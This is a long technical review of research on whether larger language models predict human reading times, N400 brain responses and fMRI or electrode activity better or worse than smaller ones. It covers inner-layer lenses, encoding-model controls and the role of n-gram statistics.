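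Garden-path sentences, which mislead readers about their structure, are a third case. In "The old man the boat", most people take "man" as a noun and have to start again when they find that it is the verb. Models predict only mild difficulty. Oh and Linzen suggest that a model may have enough memory to keep track of several structures at once. The evidence for this is weak, because the result would look the same if people's difficulty came from rebuilding the sentence rather than from a failed prediction. In that case, a model could have the same expectations as people and still underestimate their reading times.

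Experiments that restrict memory give the argument more direct support. Models generally fit reading times better when they can use only the last few words or are made to give recent words more weight. In another study, some training on biology and physics textbooks helped models predict how experts in those subjects read, but too much made the predictions worse. Oh and Linzen still describe the evidence as preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts in which nobody varied the demands on memory.

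They propose several remedies:

- Train models on about as much text as a person encounters, and choose text that resembles what people hear and read.
- Change the training objective so that a model gets some credit for a word close in meaning to the right one, such as another city instead of Tupelo.
- Remove facts from a trained model that most readers don't know.
- Make earlier words fade from the model's short-term memory, or return to recurrent networks, which have to compress everything they have processed into a summary of fixed size.

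They also want new experiments to test the theory. In one, researchers would time people as they read factual sentences, then ask them whether they already knew each fact. In another, people would read texts that require them to remember a list or a character's name, and researchers would vary the length of the list and the amount of text before the list or name comes up again.

The argument seems to conflict with the finding that larger models match people's sentence completions better. The materials may explain the difference. Jacobs and Grobol used short sentence openings, which give little scope for factual knowledge or a long memory, far less than a newspaper editorial does.

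### Spreading out the probabilities

If models are too sure of the next word, a simple correction might help. Temperature scaling flattens a model's probabilities after training:

q(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and a temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.80 and four others 0.05 each. With T = 2.5, these become 0.43 and 0.14 each. The likely word's surprisal rises from 0.3 to 1.2 bits, and each unlikely word's surprisal falls from 4.3 to 2.8 bits.

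Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, tested temperature scaling on four sizes of GPT-2. The best temperature was usually about 2.5, and it improved the fit in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On Natural Stories, the gain in log-likelihood grew by 60% for the smallest model and 89% for the largest. The gap between sizes narrowed, but the smaller models still fit better. So part of the larger models' worse fit comes from how concentrated their probabilities are, which can be corrected without removing anything the models have learned.

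The flattened probabilities are much worse at predicting text. For the smallest GPT-2 on the Dundee editorials, flattening raised the average gap between the probability the model gave its top-ranked word and how often that word was correct from 1.4 to 28.7 percentage points. Before flattening, the larger models' probabilities were generally closer to how often words actually occurred, but they predicted people's reading times less well.

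But the correction may work for a different reason than the one that inspired it. Most of the improvement came from words that the model splits into several tokens. Temperature scaling often raises the surprisal of each token, and these increases add up over the whole word. Names and rare words are the most likely to be split, so the method raises predicted reading times for the same words whose reading times large models underestimate. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg say that a fair test would need a model whose vocabulary contains every word in the reading datasets as a single token. Like the other studies so far, theirs takes surprisal from a model's final output, although surprisal from the inner layers can fit reading times better.

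### Chinese and other languages

All these results come from people reading English, and the trend is less consistent in other languages. Zhu and colleagues summarise a study of several languages by De Varda and Marelli (2023), which found that larger models were worse at predicting early eye-movement measures, such as a reader's first fixation on a word, but better at predicting late ones, such as the total time on the word, which includes any return to it.

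Zhu and colleagues ran the most controlled test outside English. They trained five Pythia-type models on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese web text and compared them on three eye-tracking datasets. The GECO-CN participants read a translated detective novel, the HKP participants read news reports, and the MECO participants read encyclopedia-style passages. The table gives the average gain in log-likelihood late in training. The rows can't be compared with each other because the datasets differ in size.

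| | 14 million | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN, first fixation | 194 | 458 | 579 | 661 | 676 |
| GECO-CN, total time | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP, first fixation | 135 | 128 | 110 | 83 | 78 |
| HKP, total time | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| MECO, first fixation | 42 | 37 | 40 | 24 | 14 |
| MECO, total time | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

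Larger models consistently fit reading times better on the novel (GECO-CN). On the encyclopedia passages (MECO), the largest model did far worse than the smallest, and on the news reports (HKP), the result depended on the measure. The effect of further training varied just as much. For total reading time, the largest model's fit peaked at about 170 million training tokens on MECO, 2.5 billion on HKP and 13.5 billion on GECO-CN. By the end of training, it had fallen from those peaks by 85%, 24% and 3%, respectively.

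The same five models produced both trends, so size alone can't determine which one appears. Zhu and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. The explanation that reading times follow n-gram statistics works for HKP and MECO but not for GECO-CN. GECO-CN is also the only story of the three, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because larger models did worse on the English GECO data, which seems to use the same Agatha Christie novel.

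Measurement may also have affected the results. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the researchers had to match the word boundaries in each dataset to the model's tokens. The two agreed without adjustment for 80% of the text units in HKP but only 50% in GECO-CN. The largest Chinese model is also small by current standards, and the trend on GECO-CN could reverse at a larger size.

### Training on a human amount of text

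In *Bigger is not always better* (2025), Wilcox, Hu and colleagues argue that psychologists need models trained on no more text than a child encounters (fewer than 100 million words). They attribute recent models' poor fit to reading times to size and training text together. They also want such models for research on how children learn language, since a model that needs thousands of times more text than a child does can't show what a child could learn.

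In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, entrants trained models on either 10 million or 100 million words. More than half of the standard training text came from speech, including speech to children. Some of the best models scored within a few percentage points of people on tests of grammar. But the winning model went through its text hundreds of times, which no child does. The tests covered grammar and the meaning of sentences, so a good score did not show that a model would predict reading times well.

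The Pythia results give some reason to doubt that training on a human-scale amount of text would give the best fit to reading times. Those models fit best after about two billion tokens and were still improving at 100 million. But Aoyama and Wilcox's smaller models peaked much earlier, so the best amount of text depends on how a model is trained. Oh and Linzen also recommend human-scale training, but they note that nobody yet knows whether the BabyLM text would give a model human-like memory.

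## Brain responses and inner layers: whether the trend depends on what is measured

Larger models fit reading times worse than smaller ones when surprisal from the model's final layer is compared with the time people spend on each word. But larger models better predict the N400, an electrical brain response, and their inner layers often fit reading times about as well as small models do. Larger models also tend to predict activity across the brain better, although researchers disagree about how much of that improvement is real.

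### The N400

About 400 milliseconds after someone reads or hears a word, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative change in voltage, the N400. It is larger when the word fits its context poorly. For example, "socks" produces a larger N400 than "butter" after "He spread the warm bread with". Researchers can fit regressions to the size of the N400, as they do to reading times, and measure how much adding a model's surprisal improves the fit.

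In *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, Michaelov and Bergen (2026) used surprisals from the same Pythia models to predict N400 data from nine published studies and reading times from four datasets, including Dundee, Provo and Natural Stories. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were tested at different points in training. During the first two billion tokens of training, the fit to reading times improved, while the fit to the N400 stayed poor. After that, larger models and models trained on more text fit reading times worse and the N400 better. Further training improved the N400 fit most in the larger models.

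The evidence was stronger for the N400 than for reading times. If model size made no difference, an effect as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries for the N400 and about once in 40 for reading times.

On standard language tests, the models improved most at simple next-word prediction during the first two billion tokens, then became increasingly good at producing text that makes sense. Michaelov and Bergen therefore suggest that reading times depend more on the surface statistics of text and the N400 more on meaning.

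Some of the difference between the two trends could also come from the texts. Many N400 experiments use single sentences written to make one word more or less expected, while the reading-time datasets mostly use continuous passages such as stories and articles. Larger models also match people's completions of short experimental sentences better than smaller models do.

The trend also differs between measures of brain activity, so the contrast is not simply between brains and behaviour. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity by several seconds. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families on two fMRI datasets. In the Natural Stories dataset, 78 people listened to stories, and in the Pereira dataset,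 a few people read sentences from short passages. Larger models fit both datasets worse. When Lin and Schuler averaged the responses across participants, the decline remained significant for the stories but not for the passages. Their regressions did not control for word frequency, which could account for some of the effect of surprisal. Still, when the predictor is surprisal, the trend for fMRI is more like the trend for reading times than the trend for the N400.

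### Predictions from inner layers

Each layer of a Transformer passes a revised vector for every token to the next layer, and normally only the last vector becomes a prediction. A method called the logit lens skips the remaining layers and turns an earlier vector into a prediction:

p(w | context, layer l) = softmax(LayerNorm(h_l) × W)[w]

Here h_l is the vector from layer l, and LayerNorm rescales it as the model would at the end. W is the table of numbers that the model normally uses to convert its last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

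softmax(s)[w] = exp(s_w) / Σ exp(s_v)

In an invented example, a model has a vocabulary of only three words. After "The dog chased the", its last layer gives "cat" a score of 2, "ball" 1 and "moon" 0. These scores convert to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so "cat" has a surprisal of 0.6 bits. If an inner layer's scores for the same words are 1, 1 and 0.5, the probabilities are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23, and the surprisal of "cat" is 1.4 bits.

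Inner layers may encode information differently from the last layer, which would make such predictions unreliable. A variant called the tuned lens first passes the vector through an extra transformation, trained on ordinary text to bring each layer's predictions close to the final layer's. Neither method uses data from readers.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to 21 GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 6 to 64 layers, and the tuned lens to 14 of them. They compared the resulting surprisals with 17 sets of human measurements (they count 15 datasets in the text). These included self-paced reading times, the N400, first-pass gaze durations (how long the eyes stay on a word before first leaving it) and response times in the Maze task, in which people choose the plausible next word from two options.

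Some of the measurements come from the same texts, so differences between them are less likely to come from the materials. The table gives the average gain in log-likelihood (multiplied by 1,000) from adding surprisal computed with the logit lens, for each fifth of the layers.

| | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.59 | 23.75 | 21.16 | 13.37 | 7.11 |
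| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.63 | 4.26 | 8.22 | 18.19 | 31.81 |
| UCL sentences, self-paced reading | 24.51 | 23.35 | 18.84 | 7.80 | 1.81 |
| UCL sentences, first-pass gaze | 22.62 | 26.24 | 25.12 | 15.55 | 5.02 |
| UCL sentences, N400 | 57.45 | 33.30 | 14.01 | 12.89 | 32.26 |
| ZuCo sentences, first-pass gaze | 34.84 | 35.39 | 31.97 | 23.08 | 9.75 |
| ZuCo sentences, N400 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
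| Filler sentences, self-paced reading | 7.37 | 12.11 | 15.31 | 15.82 | 15.75 |
| Filler sentences, first-pass gaze | 8.93 | 8.07 | 8.44 | 8.98 | 12.01 |
| Filler sentences, Maze | 4.72 | 2.99 | 7.53 | 35.86 | 83.16 |

For Natural Stories, early layers fit self-paced reading best and late layers fit the Maze task best. The text is the same, so the measure must matter. The N400 results are less clear. In the UCL data, the earliest layers fit best with the logit lens, but the latest fit best with the tuned lens. In ZuCo, surprisal hardly improved the N400 regression at any layer, which limits what would otherwise be a very good comparison, since the same people had their eye movements and brain responses recorded at the same time. For the filler sentences, later layers fit all three measures well.

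Across all the data, the N400 and the Maze task matched later layers than gaze did, even when Kuribayashi and colleagues used only words at the ends of sentences and clauses. They propose that early layers resemble fast stages of human processing and late layers resemble slower ones. Readers usually move on from a word after about 200 milliseconds, before the N400 peaks. But the pattern did not clearly extend to some other measures, such as the time people spend on a word when they return to it. The Maze task also makes people use context to choose a word, so it may match later layers for that reason rather than because it is slow.

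### Whether the best layer favours deep models

Kuribayashi and colleagues then compared models by size. With the last layer, they found the same mixed trends as earlier studies. When they used the best-fitting layer in each model, larger models generally fit at least as well as smaller ones. The correlation between size and fit was positive on average across the datasets and both lenses. The clearest exception was the Maze task on Natural Stories, where larger models fit worse whichever layer was used.

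Comparing models by their best layer favours deeper models because they have more layers to choose from. If the layers' scores differed only by independent random noise, the best of 6 layers would score about 1.3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 64 about 2.3. Neighbouring layers make similar predictions, so the true advantage is smaller, but it could still create a slight upward trend with size.

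To check that their result did not depend on a few layers that scored well by chance, Kuribayashi and colleagues counted how many inner layers of each large model beat the best final-layer score in its family. In GPT-2 and OPT models with more than a billion parameters, the share was typically about 80% with the logit lens. The share varied more among Pythia models. On the Dundee editorials, it was 0% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 73% for the 12-billion-parameter model. With the tuned lens, the share sometimes fell to about a third.

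Many inner layers of large models fit reading times at least as well as small models' final outputs do. It is less certain that large models would fit better if small models could also use their best layer, because this comparison leaves out small models' inner layers. A fairer test would be to choose each model's layer using data from one group of readers and score it on data from another.

The result also doesn't make a large model's actual predictions any more human-like. The early layers that fit reading times predict text less well than the final layer and use less context. Their advantage over the final layer in fitting reading times is greatest on long and rare words, which large models predict too well to match human reading times. Kuribayashi and colleagues describe the large model as containing a smaller, more human-like one, and the later layers then improve on the smaller model's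 predictions in ways that many readers don't.

They also tested five multilingual models on eye movements in 13 languages. An earlier layer fit better than the last one in 55 of 66 comparisons, but larger models still fit worse in several languages. The middle layers of multilingual models may represent other languages in a form close to English, which would make the lens less accurate for those languages.

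### Predicting brain activity from whole vectors

Surprisal is only one number per word, while a model's vectors contain hundreds or thousands. An encoding model is a regression that uses all of them to predict brain activity. Researchers play a story to people in a scanner, run the transcript through a language model and record the vector for each word at a chosen layer. They then fit a separate regression for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue:

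predicted activity = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

The h values come from the language model, and the regression chooses the weights w. With so many weights, an ordinary regression could fit random noise, so researchers usually use ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

minimise Σ (actual − predicted)² + λ Σ w²

A larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero. The researchers test the predictions by correlating them with brain activity during stories they did not use to fit the weights.

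*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used brain scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. The average correlation between predicted and measured brain responses rose by about 15% from the 125-million-parameter OPT model to the 30-billion-parameter one, and by roughly 4.4% for each tenfold increase in size across the family. The amount of brain data mattered much more than model size, since ten times as many stories raised the smallest model's score by 122%.

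The fit stopped improving above 30 billion parameters, which Antonello and colleagues attribute to the size of the vectors. Blood oxygen responds slowly, so their regressions included each vector at four delays, from two to eight seconds. This quadrupled the number of predictors, which had to be fitted from about 33,000 measurements per voxel.

| OPT model | Numbers in each vector | Predictors with four delays |
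|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 768 | 3,072 |
| 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| 13 billion | 5,120 | 20,480 |
| 30 billion | 7,168 | 28,672 |
| 66 billion | 9,216 | 36,864 |
| 175 billion | 12,288 | 49,152 |

The two largest models provide more predictors than there are measurements, which makes it harder to estimate good weights. The plateau therefore doesn't necessarily mean that these models' representations of language are less like the brain's.

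*fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) reports the upward trend in other data, within the GPT-2, OPT and Qwen1.5 families. Larger models also showed the brain's left-sided specialisation for language more clearly. OPT models did worse than newer models such as Mistral and Qwen, so size was not the only influence.

Electrodes placed directly on the brain give faster and more local measurements than fMRI. Ten epilepsy patients who had such electrodes for medical reasons listened to a 30-minute podcast, and researchers predicted activity at 160 electrodes from models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters. Larger models again predicted this activity better, including within the GPT-Neo family, whose models share the same training text. The improvement levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. The podcast has only about 5,000 words, so the rarer patterns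 that the largest models learn may not occur often enough to affect the result.

In *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of size with that of instruction tuning, post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Fifty people read five science articles in an fMRI scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers used the weights that each model's attention heads gave to earlier words, rather than vectors, to predict fMRI activity and how often readers' eyes jumped back from one word to another.

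LLaMA models predicted both measures better as they grew from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Tuned models, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, did no better than base models of the same size. The size effect appeared again with Llama 3 models and people listening to a Chinese audiobook. So larger models can be better even at predicting eye movements, when the measure is where readers look back rather than how long they spend on a word.

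The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed, however. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, describes two other studies in which tuned models fit better, by an average of 6% in one. Comparing tuned and untuned models is cleaner than comparing models of different sizes, because tuning doesn't change the number of predictors. Even in the study by Gao and colleagues, the number of attention heads, and therefore of predictors per layer, rose from 12 in the smallest GPT-2 to 64 in the largest LLaMA.

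### The vector-size objection

A regression with more predictors can fit better even if the extra predictors have little to do with language. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, tested how much this contributes to the trend. They used three sets of reading times (Natural Stories, Dundee and Provo) and the same two fMRI datasets as Lin and Schuler. With vectors from trained GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models, the fit improved with model size on three of the five datasets, worsened on Dundee, and showed no clear trend on the Natural Stories fMRI data.

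They then used untrained Pythia models, whose parameters were still random. The vectors had 512 numbers in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest. The fit rose with model size on four of the five datasets, and learning could not explain this improvement because the models had not been trained.

An untrained model still carries some information about the text. It gives each token a different random vector and mixes in the vectors of earlier tokens, so a regression can use its output to tell words and contexts apart. A longer vector can preserve more of these differences.

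To remove this advantage, Lin, Zhu and Schuler predicted the human data from each untrained model and subtracted the predictions:

residual = human response − prediction from the untrained model

They then measured how well the trained version of the same model predicted the residual. The fit now fell with model size on all five datasets, though not significantly on Pereira. They conclude that the extra predictors explain most of the apparent benefit of larger models, and that larger models may be less like human language processing.

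The first conclusion has better support than the second. In an invented example, a small model explains 10% of the variation in brain activity before training and 20% after it, while a large one explains 16% and 22%. Training adds 10 percentage points to the small model and only 6 to the large one, but the trained large model still fits better. If the trained and untrained versions of a model contain some of the same useful information, subtracting the untrained version's score removes the contribution of that information along with the advantage of a longer vector, and larger models lose more from the subtraction.

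Lin, Zhu and Schuler also used only the final layer, because that is where the model predicts the next word. In many encoding studies, an earlier layer predicts brain responses better. Antonello and colleagues got their best OPT results about three quarters of the way through the network. Final layers may specialise in predicting text in ways the brain does not share. An effect of size in the middle layers would not show up in Lin, Zhu and Schuler's test.

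Another control gives every model the same number of predictors. The researchers who recorded from epilepsy patients used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and kept 50 directions for each model. Larger models still predicted brain activity better, which is evidence that longer vectors don't explain the whole trend. However, all the models predicted it much less well than with their full vectors. The researchers also computed the directions separately for the parts of the podcast used for fitting and testing, which may have added errors because the two sets of directions need not match.

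In their review, López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to fit brain responses better, but note that Lin, Zhu and Schuler challenge this. Counting positive results can't settle the disagreement, because 22 of the 25 studies reviewed used encoding models and are open to the same objection where larger models supply more predictors.

### An equal number of units

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) also gave every model the same number of predictors, but found no reliable effect of size. To choose these predictors, they borrowed a method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network, the mostly left-sided regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of meaningless words. They ran similar material through each model and chose the 128 numbers in its internal vectors that responded most selectively to sentences. They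 tested eight sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points in training, against five brain datasets.

A large model might spread its information about language over more than 128 numbers, which would put it at a disadvantage, but AlKhamissi and colleagues report that their results held with other numbers of units. The two equal-size controls still disagree, which could be due to the models, the recordings or how researchers choose the predictors. The disagreement covers smaller models as well as very large ones, because the Pythia models in this study were no larger than the size at which the electrode results levelled off.

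AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their regressions more carefully than many earlier researchers did. The Pereira sentences belong to 24 topics. If sentences on the same topic are in both the fitting and test data, a regression can predict brain activity partly from the topic. Keeping whole topics out of the fitting data halved the trained models' scores. Untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones, mainly because they combine information from successive words. Even a simple average of the words' vectors predicted brain activity better than the last word's vector alone.

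The Pythia models predicted brain activity no better than untrained models until about 128 million tokens of training. The fit then rose sharply, peaked at about 8 billion tokens and stayed roughly level until 300 billion. In the same family, the fit to reading times peaked earlier and then declined, while the fit to the N400 kept improving. The choice of measure therefore affects when, and whether, further training appears to make a Pythia model less human-like.

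AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the early plateau reflects grammar. Scores on two sets of grammar tests, including BLiMP, levelled off at about 4 billion training tokens, while scores on knowledge and reasoning tests kept rising. The fit to the brain followed the grammar scores more closely. This makes sense if the language network mainly handles the form of sentences and other parts of the brain handle knowledge and reasoning. But two things that rise early in training will be correlated whether or not one causes the other, and the fit to the brain began to rise before the grammar scores.

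### How large a model needs to be

Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, found that model size matters up to a point. They tested newer Qwen2.5, LLaMA-3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 models, ranging from about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on fMRI data from nine people who listened to stories. They divided each prediction score by an estimate of how well one person's brain activity can be predicted from other people's, so a score of 1 would match that limit.

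In all three families, models with about 3 billion parameters did as well as larger ones, and those with 1 billion to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. In Qwen2.5, the 3-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models had the same average score to three decimal places, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.073 lower. The same pattern appeared when the nine people read the stories instead.

Oota and colleagues chose the best layer of each model and left the vectors at their normal lengths. Both choices would tend to help larger models, so neither is likely to have caused the plateau. But their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model already scored 0.924, which leaves little room for improvement. They also had only 3,737 brain measurements for fitting the regressions, about a ninth as many as Antonello and colleagues had. With more data per person, the plateau might have come at a larger model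 size.

They also tested whether a model needs all its parameters by setting half of the weights in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero, which lowered its score only from 0.924 to 0.907. Zeroing weights doesn't change the length of the model's vectors, so the test reduced the number of working parameters while keeping the number of predictors the same. A trained model can apparently lose many of its parameters and still predict brain responses well, although a model trained at half the size might not.

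The smallest models are evidence against the grammar explanation. They did about as well as the 3-billion-parameter models on tests of grammar, meaning and discourse, but they predicted brain activity less well. Good scores on language tests are therefore not enough for a good fit to the brain.

A good fit to the brain doesn't guarantee a good fit to reading times either. In the Pythia models, AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the two rose together during the first two billion tokens of training. After that, the relationship disappeared, and in larger models it became negative. They measured fit to reading times by a simple correlation with surprisal, without controlling for word length or frequency, so their exact figures are less reliable than those from the dedicated reading studies.

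## Which statistics of the training text larger models follow

Larger Pythia models predict the N400 better than smaller ones but reading times worse, although all were trained on the same text. Larger and smaller models may follow different statistics of that text. A model can resemble its corpus by matching the counts of short word sequences, which is what the studies of colours and sentence completions measured, or by giving accurate probabilities in every context, however long. As models grow, one kind of resemblance can weaken while the other gets stronger.

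### Closeness to the whole text

Training lowers a model's loss, which is its average surprisal over a whole text. In any one context, average surprisal is the entropy of the next word plus the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the corpus. If P(c) is how often context c occurs, averaging over all contexts splits the loss in the same way:

loss = Σ P(c) H(p_c) + Σ P(c) D(p_c‖q_c)

Here p_c and q_c are the corpus's and the model's probabilities for the next word in context c. The first sum is the entropy of the text, which is the same for every model, and the second is the model's divergence from the text. So if a larger model's loss is 0.2 bits lower than a smaller one's on the same text, its divergence is also 0.2 bits lower. By this standard, any model with a lower loss is more like the corpus. The comparison needs text held back from training, because a model can lower its loss on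 training passages by memorising them.

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues split a model's loss into the entropy of the data and the model's divergence from the data. As models grow, their loss on images and video approaches a floor, which the researchers take as an estimate of the entropy. This assumes that an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data would match the text or images exactly. For language, they found no sign yet of a floor, and their formula has the loss falling by about 15% for each tenfold increase in parameters. Researchers can therefore tell which of two language models is closer to the text, but not how far either is from a perfect match.

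### Why a better model departs from short counts

In an invented corpus, "hot" occurs 1,000 times, and the next word is always "dog" or "water". In 400 cases the passage is about a bath, and "water" follows 90% of the time. In the other 600 it is about a street fair, and "water" follows 10% of the time. Overall, "dog" follows "hot" 580 times and "water" 420 times.

| | "Water" in bath passages | "Water" in fair passages | Average surprisal |
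|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 90% | 10% | – |
| Model that copies the bigram counts | 42% | 42% | 0.98 bits |
| Model that uses the whole passage | 90% | 10% | 0.47 bits |

After "She filled the bath with hot", the bigram model predicts "dog". It matches the bigram counts perfectly but diverges from the corpus by 0.51 bits, the difference between the two surprisals. A model must depart from those counts to get below 0.98 bits. A fall in n-gram correlation, like the one in the sentence-completion study, is therefore compatible with a better fit to the corpus.

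Real text contains a lot of information beyond short sequences. The mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and thought that knowing more than about 100 earlier characters hardly helped. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated his game with four language models of about 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. On web pages, the models' surprisal kept falling slowly as context grew to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. On poems, it seemed to level off. When Scheibner and colleagues trained a model themselves, it learned to use short contexts quickly and long ones gradually.

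Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, explain why long contexts take so much training text. The statistical link between two tokens n places apart weakens roughly as n^(−β), where β depends on the text. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent links of about P^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a token only if the real link is stronger than the chance ones, so the longest usable context is about

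n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

If β were 1, a hundred times as much training text would make the usable context ten times as long. Cagnetta and colleagues also measured how fast entropy falls as the context gets longer, and used both measurements to predict how quickly the loss would fall with more training text. The predictions closely matched results from GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles. These models were always large enough for the data, so the theory doesn't cover the effect of model size.

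### From word frequencies to longer sequences

Models first learn the statistics that span the fewest words. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that early in training, models' predictions approached each word's overall frequency, then bigram probabilities (how likely a word is given the one before it), and then moved away from both. Some of the early movement toward bigram probabilities was a side effect of matching word frequencies, since bigram probabilities partly reflect how common each word is.

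Michaelov and colleagues extended the comparison to sequences of up to five words. They tested 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint and each random starting point separately. The models included Transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, as well as Mamba and RWKV models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. For about 78,000 words in sentences absent from the training text, they correlated each model's log probability with the n-gram log probability.

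The correlation with single-word frequency peaked first, followed by the correlations with bigrams, trigrams and longer sequences. In Pythia, the bigram and trigram correlations peaked after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. The correlations with short n-grams then fell, and they fell further in larger models. By the end of training, small and large models correlated about equally with longer n-grams, but small models still correlated more strongly with short ones, perhaps because they lack the capacity to replace them with anything better. The Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million parameters and trained on only about two billion tokens, so the evidence for an effect of size comes only from Transformers.

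Michaelov and colleagues also used regression to predict each model's log probabilities from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its semantic similarity to the context, meaning how close the word's vector is to the average vector of the words before it. Together, these three measures explained up to 98% of the variance in the log probabilities.

That figure describes a brief period early in training, when the influence of word frequency was strongest and the regressions explained between 86% and 98%, depending on the model. The share then dropped sharply, especially in the largest Pythia models, though it stayed above 50%. During this decline, the largest models also began to outperform the smaller ones on standard language tests, so the unexplained part probably includes much of what makes them better.

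The choice of test words probably raised the share as well. Each word had to be a single token, and the sentences had no capitalised words after the first, which excluded most names and many rare words, where larger models have their greatest advantage. The context was never longer than one sentence. A regression can also explain much of the variance by separating common words from uncommon ones, without correctly choosing between "hot dog" and "hot water". Still, the result shows that simple statistics account for at least half of the variation in a 12-billion-parameter model's predictions for ordinary words. Even late in training, models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts would suggest.

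Large models can still predict from word pairs when a text has no longer-range structure, even though their predictions for ordinary sentences depend less on them. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, generated nonsense text that had the same word-pair frequencies as Pythia's training text but no longer-range structure. The models predicted this text increasingly well for the first 64 to 256 training steps and then worse until about step 1,000. After that, larger models improved again and surpassed their earlier best. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the later improvement was greater further into each sequence, which suggests that the model was inferring the kind of text from context. The smallest models tended to get worse again late in training.

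### The n-gram account of reading times

In Pythia, the fit to reading times also peaks at about two billion training tokens. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) argue that the timing matches because reading times mostly reflect short n-grams, so a model predicts them best when its own predictions are most like short n-grams.

The researchers used two eye-tracking datasets, Provo and GECO. Provo has average reading times from 470 readers for 2,449 words, and GECO has them from 14 readers for 43,251 words. The researchers first tested plain n-gram counts from six corpora, the largest with trillions of tokens. On Provo, unigram and bigram surprisal generally correlated best with reading times, and the correlation fell with each longer n-gram. Using more text tended to weaken the correlation for longer sequences, but not for unigrams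 or bigrams.

They then tested checkpoints from three families of models: Pythia, Gemstone (22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters), and a public reproduction of GPT-2. For each checkpoint, they calculated how strongly the model's surprisals correlate with n-gram surprisals and with reading times. Next, they correlated these two numbers across the checkpoints in each family. A result near 1 means that the checkpoints whose surprisals correlate most with n-gram surprisals are also those whose surprisals correlate most with reading times. The table gives the results for the time people spend on a word before first leaving it.

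| | Provo, unigram | Provo, bigram | Provo, trigram | GECO, unigram | GECO, bigram | GECO, trigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.743 | 0.993 | 0.952 | 0.377 | 0.967 | 0.957 |
| GPT-2 reproduction | 0.772 | 0.989 | 0.918 | 0.643 | 0.974 | 0.945 |
| Gemstone | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.959 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.970 |

These numbers are very high, but they don't measure how well any model predicts reading times. They would be just as high if every model predicted poorly, as long as the two correlations rose and fell together.

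The analysis also used raw reading times, without removing the effects of word length and frequency. Common words are usually short, and people read short words quickly, so a model that mostly tracks frequency will correlate with reading times for that reason alone. This can't fully explain the results, because Pythia's unigram results are much weaker than its bigram results. But a bigram probability also depends partly on frequency, and the analysis can't separate the two influences. Earlier studies that controlled for frequency still found that larger models fit reading times worse.

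The reason Michaelov and Levy give for expecting n-grams to matter is that eye movements are fast. Suppose a reader spends 250 milliseconds on one word, 40 moving to the next, and 250 on that one. The brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement, so it has to start preparing to leave the second word no later than

250 + 40 + 250 − 110 = 430 milliseconds

after the reader first looked at the word before it. (Michaelov and Levy put the limit at 450.) The N400 for that earlier word lasts from about 300 to 500 milliseconds, so the brain is still working on its meaning. The decision to move on must sometimes rest on a shallow grasp of the context, and an n-gram prediction requires only that the reader has recognised the last word or two.

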